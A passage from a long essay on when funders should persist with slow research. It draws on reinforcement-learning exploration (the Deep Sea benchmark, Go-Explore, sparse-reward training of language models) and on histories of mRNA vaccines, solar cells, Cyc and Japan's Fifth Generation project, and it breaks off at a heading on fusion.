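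If there is treasure, the full sequence scores 0.99. With *N* = 20, a diver who gets the first 19 moves right and the last one wrong scores −0.0095, the worst score possible. One who goes wrong immediately scores 0. Until a diver opens the chest, the attempts that came closest to it have the lowest scores.

An agent that presses buttons at random has a 1 in 2*ᴺ* chance of reaching the chest in any episode, so it needs 2*ᴺ* episodes on average. That is about a million for *N* = 20 and 1.1 trillion for *N* = 40. Running copies in parallel barely helps, because a thousandfold increase in searchers makes up for only ten extra steps. For *N* = 40, a thousand independent searchers would still need about 1.1 billion episodes each.

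Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, found a similar limit in language models. On some problems about whether points in a network are connected, it takes exponentially many short chains of reasoning to match one long chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) likewise reports that taking a majority vote among parallel answers helped only slightly on long tasks, but it notes that the same technique is highly competitive in mathematics, so the limit does not apply to every task.

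Learning from the scores does not solve Deep Sea either. An agent that always acts on its best estimate never goes to the chest, because treasure and a bomb are equally likely and the trip costs money. If it also makes occasional random moves, it still needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes. An agent that pays only for actions it learns from immediately also gives up, because once it knows the buttons in the first square, moving right again costs money and teaches it nothing until the next step. A funder who requires every grant to produce a finding of its own would give up at the same point.

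Yet Deep Sea is easy for an agent that remembers which button moved it right, presses that button whenever it returns, and guesses only in new squares. From each failed episode it learns the correct button for at least one more square, information that is missing from the score, so it opens the chest within *N* episodes. For *N* = 40, it needs about 20 on average.

### Committing to one hypothesis for a whole episode

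That rule is specific to Deep Sea. Osband and colleagues wanted a general method of deep exploration, which means accepting lower reward for several steps to reach a state where the agent can learn something. An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it finds otherwise. Another approach uses randomized value functions. A value function estimates the total future reward from each action in each state. Before every episode, the agent randomly draws a value function that fits what it has seen so far, then acts on it until the episode ends. In Deep Sea, about half the draws favour the chest, so the search takes about twice as long as the optimistic one.

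| Way of searching | Episodes for *N* = 20 | Episodes for *N* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Always act on the best estimate | Never learns | Never learns |
| Press buttons at random | About 1 million | About 1.1 trillion |
| Assume treasure until proved wrong | At most 20 | At most 40 |
| Draw one hypothesis per episode | At most 40 on average | At most 80 on average |

The agent has to keep its hypothesis for the whole episode. Suppose it already knows what every button does but draws a new guess about the chest at each step. To reach the chest, it would have to draw "treasure" 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million episodes. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) describes how an agent that keeps redrawing can move left and then right, undoing its progress although it has learned nothing new.

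In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) built this commitment into a neural network with several output branches, each with its own value estimates. The branches come to agree only about states the agent has visited often. The agent picks one branch at random and follows it for a whole episode. If that branch puts a high value on an unvisited state, the agent heads for it even when it is many steps away. This method solved long chains of states on which the same network failed when it switched branches at every step. On 49 Atari games, it reached human-level scores about 30% faster than the standard method, with similar peak scores. The gain was modest partly because small rewards already mark the right path in many of those games.

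If an agent has never seen a reward, all the branches may learn to predict zero everywhere. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prevented this by adding to each branch a second, random network that training cannot change. Their agent solved versions of Deep Sea with up to 60 steps, and its learning time grew roughly as the cube of the number of steps. Doubling the route from 30 to 60 steps therefore made learning take about eight times as long, whereas random search would take about a billion times as long.

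### Novelty bonuses and Go-Explore

Novelty bonuses reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely seen. Researchers often tested them on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb ladders, jump between platforms and avoid an enemy before scoring any points. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a standard agent that explored with random moves still had a score of zero after 200 million frames. Agents with bonuses got further, but *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) found that newer bonuses gave no significant improvement on hard games and could do worse than simple random moves on easy ones.

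Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blame poor exploration on two faults. An agent may lose track of a promising area, or it may keep exploring on its way back to that area and never arrive. If an agent makes a random move 5% of the time and a route needs 100 exact moves, it will complete the route without a random move only about 0.6% of the time.

Go-Explore saves the states it has visited, treating similar screens as one. It picks a promising state, restores the game to that point, explores from there with random actions, and saves any new states it finds. In Deep Sea, it would need about two guesses per step instead of having to guess the whole sequence at once. The saved routes work only if the game behaves identically each time, so a second phase trains a neural network to follow them when the game varies.

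Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human. On Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules, it averaged 6,954. Another test used a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. A leading algorithm found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did a method that used a novelty bonus. Go-Explore found routes to every shelf, and networks trained on those routes succeeded 99% of the time.

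### Language models that never get the answer right

Language models face the same obstacle when they train on hard problems. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. As long as every attempt fails, these differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

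Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, gave a model a family of programming puzzles that it could not solve in 128 tries. Rewarding only complete solutions produced no progress. Partial credit for each test a program passed helped for about 100 training steps, but progress then stalled with complete solutions below 0.01%. When they used partial credit as a warm-up and then rewarded only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before jumping to nearly 100%.

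Anyone who had stopped that run at step 400 would have recorded a failure. The run that never worked also looked flat, so a flat curve alone does not justify waiting. A count of complete solutions would have been more useful than the curve. Each step included 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.5% would give about four solutions per step to learn from, while 0.01% would give about one every 13 steps.

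In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find a path through a network with ten branches, each ten points long. Ordinary training failed, as did three methods meant for scarce rewards. The model eventually learned the task when they mixed in networks with five branches of five points. Mixing in networks with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and stop. Nor did very short branches, because the model could look up the answer.

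Adding easy problems to training can also do harm. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained a model on 256 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 128 tries each. In some runs they added easier problems, and in others they also showed the model the opening of a human solution to each hard problem. The table gives the share of single attempts in which the trained model solved a hard problem without such help.

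| Training problems | Without partial solutions | With partial solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% |

Training concentrated on problems where the model already earned rewards, and the model got worse at the rest. When it had 16 tries at each problem, its success rate fell less, from 33% to 25%. The two studies are compatible if easy tasks help only when they exercise the skill the hard task needs. In a separate test with one easy and one hard problem, Qu and colleagues found that a closely related easy problem did less harm than an unrelated one.

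This work has also returned to methods that commit to an approach. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a second model reviews a failed attempt and rewrites the instructions, which then stay fixed throughout the next attempt. This let robot-control and reasoning models learn even when they started with zero reward. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) similarly varies the strategy a model states in words, rather than its individual actions.

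### How far research resembles Deep Sea

The comparison fits a research programme that needs several results before anyone benefits. mRNA medicines, for example, needed both a molecule the body would tolerate and a way to get it into cells. A team that changes direction after each disappointing year is like the agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step. Adding more such teams would help as little as adding random searchers.

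Most research is easier than Deep Sea because partial results are informative. A chemist can test whether a molecule enters cells long before testing whether it cures anyone. When a team can check its steps separately, as in Steinhardt's example, where this cuts the number of trials from 1,000 to 30, it should have some successes along the way. If it has none, it's a poor excuse that the project can't succeed until every step works.

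Research is also harder because nobody can restore a laboratory to an earlier point, whereas Ecoffet and colleagues could return instantly to any saved state. A research group that loses its funding also loses people and skills that a later group may have to replace. Keeping the code, materials and records of failed attempts is a partial substitute for Go-Explore's archive.

The greatest difference is that a research direction may have no reward at the end. The diver knows where the chest is and how many moves it takes to reach it. One visit shows what it holds, and the penalty for the trip is only a hundredth of the treasure's value, so the diver loses little by being optimistic. A researcher who fails at step 40 can always say that step 41 will work, so the same optimism could continue forever. The language-model experiments also used problems with known answers, and *POPE* needed human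 solutions to start from. They show that patience can work when a solution exists, but a funder of new research doesn't know whether one does.

### Funding a sequence and choosing its milestones

When steps pay only in combination, a funder should value them together. Suppose a programme has five steps that each cost one unit and succeed 80% of the time, and only the fifth brings a return, worth 20 units. The chance of completing all five is 33%, so the expected return is 6.6 units. If the funder stops at the first failed step, the expected cost is 3.4 units, which leaves an expected profit of 3.2. After three successes, the funder has spent three units and earned nothing, but finishing has an expected cost of 1.8 units and an expected return of 12.8.

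A funder who commits to the whole sequence can still stop when a step fails beyond repair. Paying for all five steps regardless would reduce the expected profit to 1.6. If each step had a 50% chance of success, the programme would lose money on average even if the funder stopped promptly after a failure.

The funder also needs intermediate signals that track the goal. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that a convenient measure can mislead. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to a coffee machine may end up in a dead end or knock over furniture on the way. A milestone is more trustworthy if the final result requires it and no shortcut can reach it, a test the two-branch networks would have failed. Even a useful milestone can stop being informative, as partial credit did after 100 steps, so the team should keep attempting the complete task and counting the rare successes. If nobody can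 name a suitable milestone, the only reason to continue is the original estimate that the direction is good, and the funder should commit only as much as that estimate justifies.

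## Technologies that paid off after decades: mRNA medicines and solar cells

Messenger RNA (mRNA) medicines took 30 years to get from the first promising animal experiment to an approved product. Solar cells took even longer to get from a working device to cheap electricity. People who argue for patience cite both, but funders could see progress much more easily in solar cells. Anyone could follow the falling price of the cells, while mRNA researchers worked for long periods with little sign that they were getting closer.

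### mRNA in the 1990s

Cells use mRNA as temporary instructions for making proteins. If doctors could deliver custom mRNA into a patient's cells, the cells would make a protein the patient lacks, or the harmless piece of a virus needed for a vaccine. By the mid-1980s, biologists could produce mRNA in quantity in a test tube.

The first animal experiments with mRNA had good results. In 1990 researchers injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the protein it encoded. *A Comparison of Plasmid DNA and mRNA as Vaccine Technologies* describes a 1992 experiment in which injecting mRNA for a hormone into the brains of rats corrected a disease. In 1993, mRNA packed in fatty bubbles called liposomes led mice to produce immune cells against influenza.

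A careful funder in 1993 would have known that the idea could work but had serious problems. mRNA breaks down easily, and the best carriers had side effects in animals. DNA looked more promising because it is more stable, and the 1990 experiment had worked with DNA too. According to *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in medicine, DNA vaccines then did well in small animals but not in people. The likely reason is that DNA has to enter the cell's nucleus, while mRNA only has to enter the cell. *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines* recounts that most companies working on mRNA vaccines moved their money elsewhere during the 1990s because stable liposome formulations cost too much.

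Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, continued to work on mRNA, which she hoped to use to treat conditions such as stroke. She told AFP, in an interview carried by Medical Xpress (2023), that the university demoted her as her grant rejections piled up. Fortune (2023) reports that her cells kept dying after she gave them mRNA and she could not work out why. In 1995 her superiors told her to give up the research or accept a demotion and a pay cut. She took the demotion, though she wondered whether she was "not good enough, not smart enough". The university also refused her a tenure-track post, and an official told her she was "not of faculty quality", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó* (2023).

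The university's doubts were reasonable given the evidence it had. Karikó had no major grants, her experiment kept failing for unknown reasons, and most researchers in the field preferred another molecule. But nobody knew whether the cells were reacting to mRNA in general or to some feature of laboratory-made mRNA that a chemist could change. Paying one biochemist to find out would have cost far less than developing a drug.

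### Finding the cause of the inflammation

In the late 1990s, Karikó began working with Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to make an HIV vaccine. They put mRNA into dendritic cells, which detect infections and alert the rest of the immune system. The cells reacted to the mRNA as a sign of infection and became activated. This seemed useful at first, because a vaccine is supposed to provoke an immune response, but the reaction also caused inflammation and reduced the amount of protein the cells made.

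Karikó, Weissman and their colleagues then found that stray double-stranded RNA in their samples was setting off one of the cells' sensors. They also tested four artificial RNAs, each made from just one of RNA's four building blocks, and only the one made from uridine activated the cells. Animal cells chemically modify many of the building blocks in their own RNA, but laboratory-made mRNA lacked these modifications. In 2005 Karikó and Weissman replaced the uridine with modified versions, such as pseudouridine, and the dendritic cells stopped reacting.

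*Nature* rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*, and a less prominent journal published it. Yet this result, more than any other, should have raised funders' estimate of the chance of success. It identified the cause of a failure that had puzzled people for a decade and provided a remedy, and another laboratory could check both with cells in a dish.

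It was still unclear whether mRNA would help patients. *RNA therapy* reports that the first results from an mRNA vaccine trial in people with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, came in 2008. The vaccine increased the number of immune cells that target the cancer. This is encouraging but does not prove that anyone lived longer.

### Obstacles that other fields removed

Researchers still needed a way to get mRNA into cells, which modified uridine did not provide. Pieter Cullis's group at the University of British Columbia developed lipids, or fatty molecules, whose electric charge depends on acidity. In an acidic solution they become positively charged, bind to negatively charged mRNA and form a tiny particle around it. They lose the charge in the body, which makes them less toxic. Companies then screened large numbers of these lipids for better ones. In 2018 US regulators approved a drug that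 used lipid nanoparticles to carry a different kind of RNA, so by then funders had direct evidence that the particles worked in people.

Covid vaccines also needed a stable version of the coronavirus's spike protein. Researchers had learned how to make one from earlier vaccine work at the US National Institutes of Health, according to Medical Xpress's report on the prize (2023).

| Obstacle | Solution | Who supplied it |
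|---|---|---|
| Making enough mRNA | Enzymes from viruses that infect bacteria | Molecular biologists in the 1980s |
| Inflammation | Modified building blocks | mRNA researchers |
| Getting mRNA into cells | Lipid nanoparticles | Specialists in delivering DNA and RNA |
| An unstable spike protein | A stabilised version | Researchers working on other vaccines |
| The cost of large, fast trials | Emergency funding in 2020 | Governments and companies |

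mRNA researchers themselves solved the inflammation problem, and more money in 1995 might have brought that solution forward. It would not by itself have produced a safe carrier. A funder who stopped paying in 1995 could have written two sensible revival conditions: an explanation for the dying cells, and a carrier that animals tolerate.

The 2020 trials measured efficacy, the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the risk of illness compared with a placebo. In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, 8 vaccinated people and 162 people in a placebo group of about the same size fell ill with Covid, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. In Moderna's trial, it was 94%. These figures apply to the original variant of the virus (Nordic Life Science, *The Nobel Prize in Medicine 2023*, 2023). Covid vaccines of all types saved an estimated 14.4 to 19.8 million lives in their first year (Quanta Magazine, *Nobel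 Prize Awarded to mRNA Vaccine Scientists*, 2023).

Karikó was interested in strokes and Weissman in HIV, but the first great success of mRNA research was the COVID-19 vaccines. No funder in 1995 could have forecast a coronavirus pandemic. Anyone who judged the research in 2019 by its original goals would have called it a disappointment.

### Cancelled vaccines and a successful cancer trial

The US government cut funding for mRNA vaccines even after their success in 2020. In August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at its agency for emergency medical research. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, and the department said it made the decision because the vaccines are ineffective against respiratory infections such as Covid and flu, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA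 Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). In May it had revoked a contract of nearly $600 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. Other uses of mRNA within the department could continue.

The department's reason, taken as a general claim, is contradicted by the 2020 trials. A narrower claim has more support, because protection against infection weakened as the virus changed, though protection against severe illness lasted better. A vaccine programme for future pandemics can deliver its main benefit only when there is a pandemic, so a few years without one are not evidence that the programme has failed. It is too early to know whether any of the cancelled projects was a good one.

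Researchers first tried an mRNA cancer vaccine in mice in 1995, and cancer research on mRNA continued with company funding. Moderna and Merck tested a vaccine made for each patient, with mRNA that encodes mutated proteins from the patient's own tumour. Their trial of 1,137 patients at high risk of relapse was the first late-stage success for an mRNA cancer vaccine, according to Ynetnews' *Moderna, Merck mRNA melanoma vaccine succeeds in first late-stage cancer trial* (2026). After melanoma surgery, patients who received the vaccine with the immune drug pembrolizumab had a 42% lower risk of recurrence or death than those who received pembrolizumab alone, as Steinzor (2026) reports in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*.

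Moderna's and Merck's shares fell on their cancer vaccine results, although the results met Wall Street's expectations (Gardner, 2026, *Moderna, Merck shares fall on eagerly anticipated cancer vaccine results*). A funder who used share prices to judge the science would have misread the trial. It is strong evidence against giving up on mRNA medicines as a whole, though it does not show that the cancelled flu vaccines would have worked.

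### Solar cells before they were cheap

Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company AT&T, unveiled the first practical solar cell in 1954. The silicon cell converted 6% of the light that hit it into electricity, while older selenium cells had converted only tenths of one per cent, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A news story from the time, reprinted in Scientific American's *Celebrating the birth of the solar cell*, reported that Bell's scientists expected straightforward engineering to raise the figure to 10%. Efficiency in fact doubled within 18 months.

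The main obstacle was price, since a one-watt cell cost $286. Daryl Chapin, one of the inventors, calculated in 1956 that a homeowner would need $1.43 million worth of cells, or 5,000 watts at that price. Perlin's *Saved By the Space Race* quotes his conclusion that "we have not advanced to where we can compete". Better efficiency could not close this gap, because even a perfect cell would produce only about 17 times as much power as one with an efficiency of 6%. A careful funder in 1956 would have seen that household solar power depended on a huge fall in manufacturing costs, and that there was no evidence yet that one was coming.

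A worse technology was getting more attention than Bell's solar cell. RCA, a rival company, closed the blinds to demonstrate an "atomic battery" that supposedly ran on radioactive strontium. A scientist on the project told Perlin years later that sunlight would have overpowered the strontium, and that the device would have worked on sunlight alone. Bell's cell was a million times better, but for a while its only commercial use was in toys and radios.

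Solar cells then found a use in satellites, where $286 a watt was acceptable. Hans Ziegler, a power expert for the US Army, realized that a satellite's batteries would run down in two or three weeks but solar cells would keep working. The Navy had chosen batteries alone for its Vanguard satellite, and Ziegler got that decision changed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Photovoltaics in Satellites*. Vanguard went into orbit in March 1958. Its battery-powered radio stopped transmitting within 19 days, but its solar-powered one continued for six years. As solar cells became cheaper, they also became worth buying for lighthouses, offshore rigs and railway crossings, where running a power line or replacing batteries was expensive.

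Governments paid for much of the next stage, and when one lost interest, there was usually another buyer. The 1973 oil shock drew American interest to solar power on the ground, and the Department of Energy was running a programme for it by the late 1970s. Japan began its Sunshine Project in 1974. The United States cut its solar budget sharply in the early 1980s, but Japanese firms were selling solar-powered calculators by then, and Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. From 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese manufacturers built large factories to serve that demand, and from 2011 China supported a large domestic market.

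Standard Chinese panels for export cost $0.1075 a watt at the end of September 2026 (Shanghai Metals Market, *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist*, 2026). The cheapest type in Europe cost €0.116 a watt, or about $0.13, in October (Touriño Jacobo, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*, 2026). Panels assembled in the United States cost $0.30 a watt in July (Casey, *‘Wait-and-see’ approach driving stability in US module prices, according to Anza*, 2026). Trade rules and unsold stock partly explain these differences, so a panel's price is an imperfect measure of the technology.

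### The experience curve

An experience curve, also known as Wright's law, relates the price of a product to the total amount that manufacturers have ever made:

*P* = *P*₀(*X*/*X*₀)^(−*b*)

*P*₀ is the price when total output was *X*₀, and *P* is the price when it has reached *X*. Each doubling of total output multiplies the price by 2^(−*b*). The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−*b*), is the percentage by which the price falls. If it is 20%, *b* is about 0.32, and the number of doublings *n* needed for a 99% fall comes from

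0.8ⁿ = 0.01, so *n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.8 ≈ 20.6

It therefore takes about 21 doublings. Small differences in the learning rate have enormous effects on how much the industry must produce.

| Learning rate | Doublings for a 99% fall in price | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 14 trillion times |
| 15% | 28 | 340 million times |
| 20% | 21 | 1.6 million times |
| 24% | 17 | 110,000 times |

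Solar panels fell in price from $106 a watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, to $0.38 in 2019, after installed capacity had doubled 20.9 times, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. The page gives a learning rate (the percentage fall in price with each doubling) of about 20%, but that rate would have lowered the price only to about $1. The two prices imply a rate of 24%, and a footnote gives 19.3% because of a mistake in the formula. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found a rate of 23% in their own data and cite an average of 20.2% from earlier studies.

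When a product's price falls as output grows, the extra output may have lowered the price, or the lower price may have attracted more buyers. Our World in Data cites a study of weapons production in the Second World War, when the military bought more because of the war, not because prices had dropped. Prices still fell as production grew, and fell more slowly once the war ended. This supports the idea that buying solar panels helped make them cheaper.

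### Why progress was easier to see in solar power

The experience curve gave solar funders an early and fairly cheap test. With the 1976 figures and a learning rate of 20%, the first doubling of total output would cost buyers about $28 million. Each later doubling would cost 1.6 times as much as the one before, because it takes twice as many panels at 80% of the price. After three doublings, buyers would have spent about $145 million and the price would have almost halved. The twentieth doubling alone would cost more than $200 billion, but by then the panels would be cheap enough for many people to want them anyway.

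Lafond and colleagues estimated that solar prices varied randomly by about 15% a year, roughly the size of the average yearly fall, so one bad year was weak evidence that progress had stalled. A decade of prices was much more informative. Funders could also compare prices with a target from Stone (1993), who wrote in *Photovoltaics* that solar cells would supply bulk power once their electricity cost less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Funders who doubted that solar cells would ever reach that target could at least check whether costs were getting closer to it.

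mRNA had no comparable number. Karikó could measure how much protein her cells made, and she increased it by lengthening the tail of the mRNA molecule. But twice as much protein was of little use if the injection still caused inflammation or never reached the right cells. Customers did not help either. An expensive solar cell was already valuable on a satellite, whereas a half-working medicine had no market at all. In a direction like this, the most useful early spending is on finding out why the experiments fail, because an explanation can raise the odds even when the final product is no closer to sale.

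### Famous successes and survivorship bias

These two cases are famous because they worked, so they are subject to survivorship bias, like the survey of neural-network researchers that missed those who had left the field. Suppose that 1,000 directions look hopeless after 15 years and 30 of them eventually succeed. Historians could write 30 books about persistence, but a funder who kept supporting all 1,000 directions would be wrong 97% of the time. The books might be much the same if 300 had succeeded, so they are poor evidence of how often persistence works.

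Data on experience curves have a similar bias. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at rates that differ between technologies. But such a study can only include technologies with years of recorded prices, which excludes most of those that never found buyers. According to Our World in Data, most technologies, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, do not follow Wright's law. A funder should therefore measure a new technology's own curve before assuming that it will behave like solar power.

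The two histories show that a good research direction can take 30 years or more to pay off, and they show some of the causes. mRNA medicines were delayed until researchers explained a failure and other fields developed a carrier. Solar cells worked from the start but needed a series of buyers to bring the price down. Knowing such causes can help a funder judge whether a particular delay has a plausible remedy.

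Delay also reduces the value of research that eventually succeeds. At an interest rate of 5%, a payoff in 30 years has to be 4.3 times as large as one today to be worth the same, and a payoff in 60 years has to be almost 19 times as large. To find out how often waiting is worthwhile, researchers would have to follow every medical technology that was struggling to win grants in 1995, including those now forgotten.

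## Long programmes that have not paid off: Cyc, the Fifth Generation project and fusion power

mRNA medicines and solar cells eventually rewarded the people who kept working on them. Cyc, Japan's Fifth Generation project and fusion power also had patient funders, but none of them has yet produced what its founders set out to make. Cyc's founder wanted to give computers common sense, Japan's government wanted a new kind of computer, and fusion researchers want electricity from the kind of reaction that powers the sun. Fusion is still undecided, because the physics has improved enormously without yet giving anyone a power station.

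### Cyc's theory of a late payoff

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist from Stanford, started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project. His staff used a logical language to write down facts too obvious for an encyclopedia to print. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

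Lenat expected Cyc's benefits to come late. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that people learn by connecting new things to similar things they already know, so a program that starts with little knowledge can learn very little. Staff would therefore begin by entering knowledge by hand, which Lenat called "priming the pump". They could add an entry by copying a similar one and changing the differences, so each addition would take less work as the knowledge base grew and closer matches became available. Eventually Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn by reading, and later by running its own experiments.

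The main test of this theory would come only "once it has a large enough accumulation of specific knowledge". But the theory also predicted that each new fact would take less and less work to add, which could be checked along the way. By 1995 Cyc's staff had spent about 100 person-years and entered about a million assertions, or 10,000 per person-year. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the writer Yuxi Liu's totals of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The later 29 million assertions therefore took about 1,900 person-years, or roughly 15,000 per person-year. That is only a 50% improvement in three decades, although the work may have become harder. The cost of each assertion seems to have fallen more steeply after 2015, perhaps because staff were by then encoding rules that business customers had already written down.

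Lenat called the exact number of assertions in Cyc a "red herring". Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and a single rule that most of them do not overlap could replace about a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". He was right, so the most widely quoted measure of Cyc's progress was a poor guide to what it could do.

The project also missed its dates. Lenat had planned for Cyc to begin learning from text in the mid-1990s, once it had a million hand-written assertions. It reached that number in 1995, but he instead expressed high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he predicted 100 million assertions by 2007, about as much as he thought a typical person knows. *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready, but it still could not learn by reading without human help.

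### What Cyc delivered, and how a rival reached its goals

Cyc did find paying customers. The Cleveland Clinic used it to turn doctors' questions about heart surgery into database searches, and American intelligence agencies paid for a collection of facts about terrorist groups. Lenat said in 2019 that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were in the system before that project began. If so, the general knowledge was reusable, as he had predicted. But users had to phrase questions in restricted English and choose among Cyc's interpretations, so Cyc was still far from being able to read.

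Outsiders could not tell how well Cyc reasoned. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) found no published evaluation and very few published examples, and said that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". Davis explained that Cyc was hard to test because, unlike a translation program, it had no single task. Checking the accuracy of its assertions would reveal little, since people had written them by hand and nearly all were presumably true. It would be more useful to measure how much common sense was missing, but nobody has a list of common sense to check against. Davis added that Cyc's customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid the bills for 30 years.

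Meanwhile, another method was making progress on the problem that Cyc was meant to solve. Researchers at IBM trained statistical models on large collections of text to predict the next word. This also looked unpromising at first. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that IBM's 1984 speech system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and needed a mainframe running overnight to process one sentence. But computers became cheaper, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules for analysing sentences. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech.

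Lenat argued in 1995 that statistics could not settle which meaning of "pen" applies in "the box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box". Language models now handle such sentences routinely, having learned from text without anyone first writing down the relevant facts about boxes. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes the models as another way of capturing knowledge, and that knowledge as extensive and easy to use but uncurated and sometimes wrong. Cycorp objected in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes and cannot explain its results. Cyc can show the chain of rules behind an answer, which is an advantage for some customers but a much smaller achievement than the general intelligence Lenat wanted.

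The first good time to shrink Cyc was 1995. The ten-year plan had ended, the million assertions had not produced a program that could learn by reading, and statistical methods had become dominant in a neighbouring field. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, one of the few independent experts to put questions to the system, did so briefly in 1994 and told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed. Lenat argued at the time that everyone else had become too pessimistic about this kind of AI just as Cyc was getting close to learning for itself. A funder could reasonably have kept a small team and asked it to show, within a few years, that Cyc could add facts from ordinary text more cheaply than people could.

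In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus is more sympathetic and credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. It was worth testing whether hand-written common sense would be enough, and ten years was a fair trial, but the case for another 2,000 person-years was much weaker.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the investment was ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and that the project employed around 100 young engineers. The sum was large for one research programme but small compared with spending in the rest of the field. Senator cites estimates that in 1985 alone companies invested about $1 billion in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by specialists.

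*Aim of the Project*, a statement by ICOT, the institute that ran the Fifth Generation project, describes a plan to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing through logic programming. In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. A rule might be that Ann is Carl's grandmother if she is the mother of one of his parents. To answer a question, the machine has to check many such conditions, and a parallel machine can check several at once. The designers hoped that one logical language could serve both the hardware and the software. Early plans also included computers that would translate languages and converse with people.

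The engineers built much of what the narrower plan required. They made workstations that ran logic programs one step at a time, then machines with many processors working in parallel and an operating system to run them. The institute described the result as the world's fastest machine for processing symbols. Bibel (1992) praised the team in an official evaluation, *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, for showing that logic could be a single framework for designing machines and software, and for the large gains it got from parallelism.

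Such praise has to be read with some care. Another evaluation, the *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), came from a researcher who had visited the institute, held a grant to work there and then taken a company-funded chair in Tokyo. These ties gave him or her inside knowledge but also a reason to be kind. Both reports are better evidence of whether the machines worked than of whether anyone needed them.

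Customers could buy ordinary computers instead, and these kept getting faster while a specialised machine was being developed. If ordinary processors improve by 50% a year and a specialised machine takes four years to build, it must be about five times as fast as the ordinary machines on sale at the start to match those on sale at the end (1.5⁴ ≈ 5). Two years after that, new ordinary machines would be more than twice as fast as the specialised one. The makers of ordinary processors could pay for constant redesigns because they had far more customers.

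American companies had already run into this problem with workstations built for Lisp, then the main AI programming language. Senator recounts that general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun overtook these machines and cost far less. The Japanese machines used a different language but had the same economic weakness. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a two-year follow-on project began in April 1993, during which the institute moved its logic language to ordinary Unix computers. The institute closed in 1995.

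The best early date for shrinking the Fifth Generation project was 1988, at the end of its second stage. The government set each stage's budget based on the results so far, so it already had a chance to make cuts, and the trouble with Lisp machines was visible by then. Supporters could point to the parallel system that the project demonstrated at its conference that year, and the government extended the final stage to four years. It would have been better to stop designing special processors and continue the research on parallel software using machines that other people were improving, as the institute did five years later.

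Supporters also argued that the project trained researchers. This is a real benefit but a weak defence of this project, because almost any well-funded computing project would have trained a hundred engineers. To justify choosing this project, supporters would need to show that its engineers learned something more valuable than they would have elsewhere.

### Fusion's forecasts and its measure of progress

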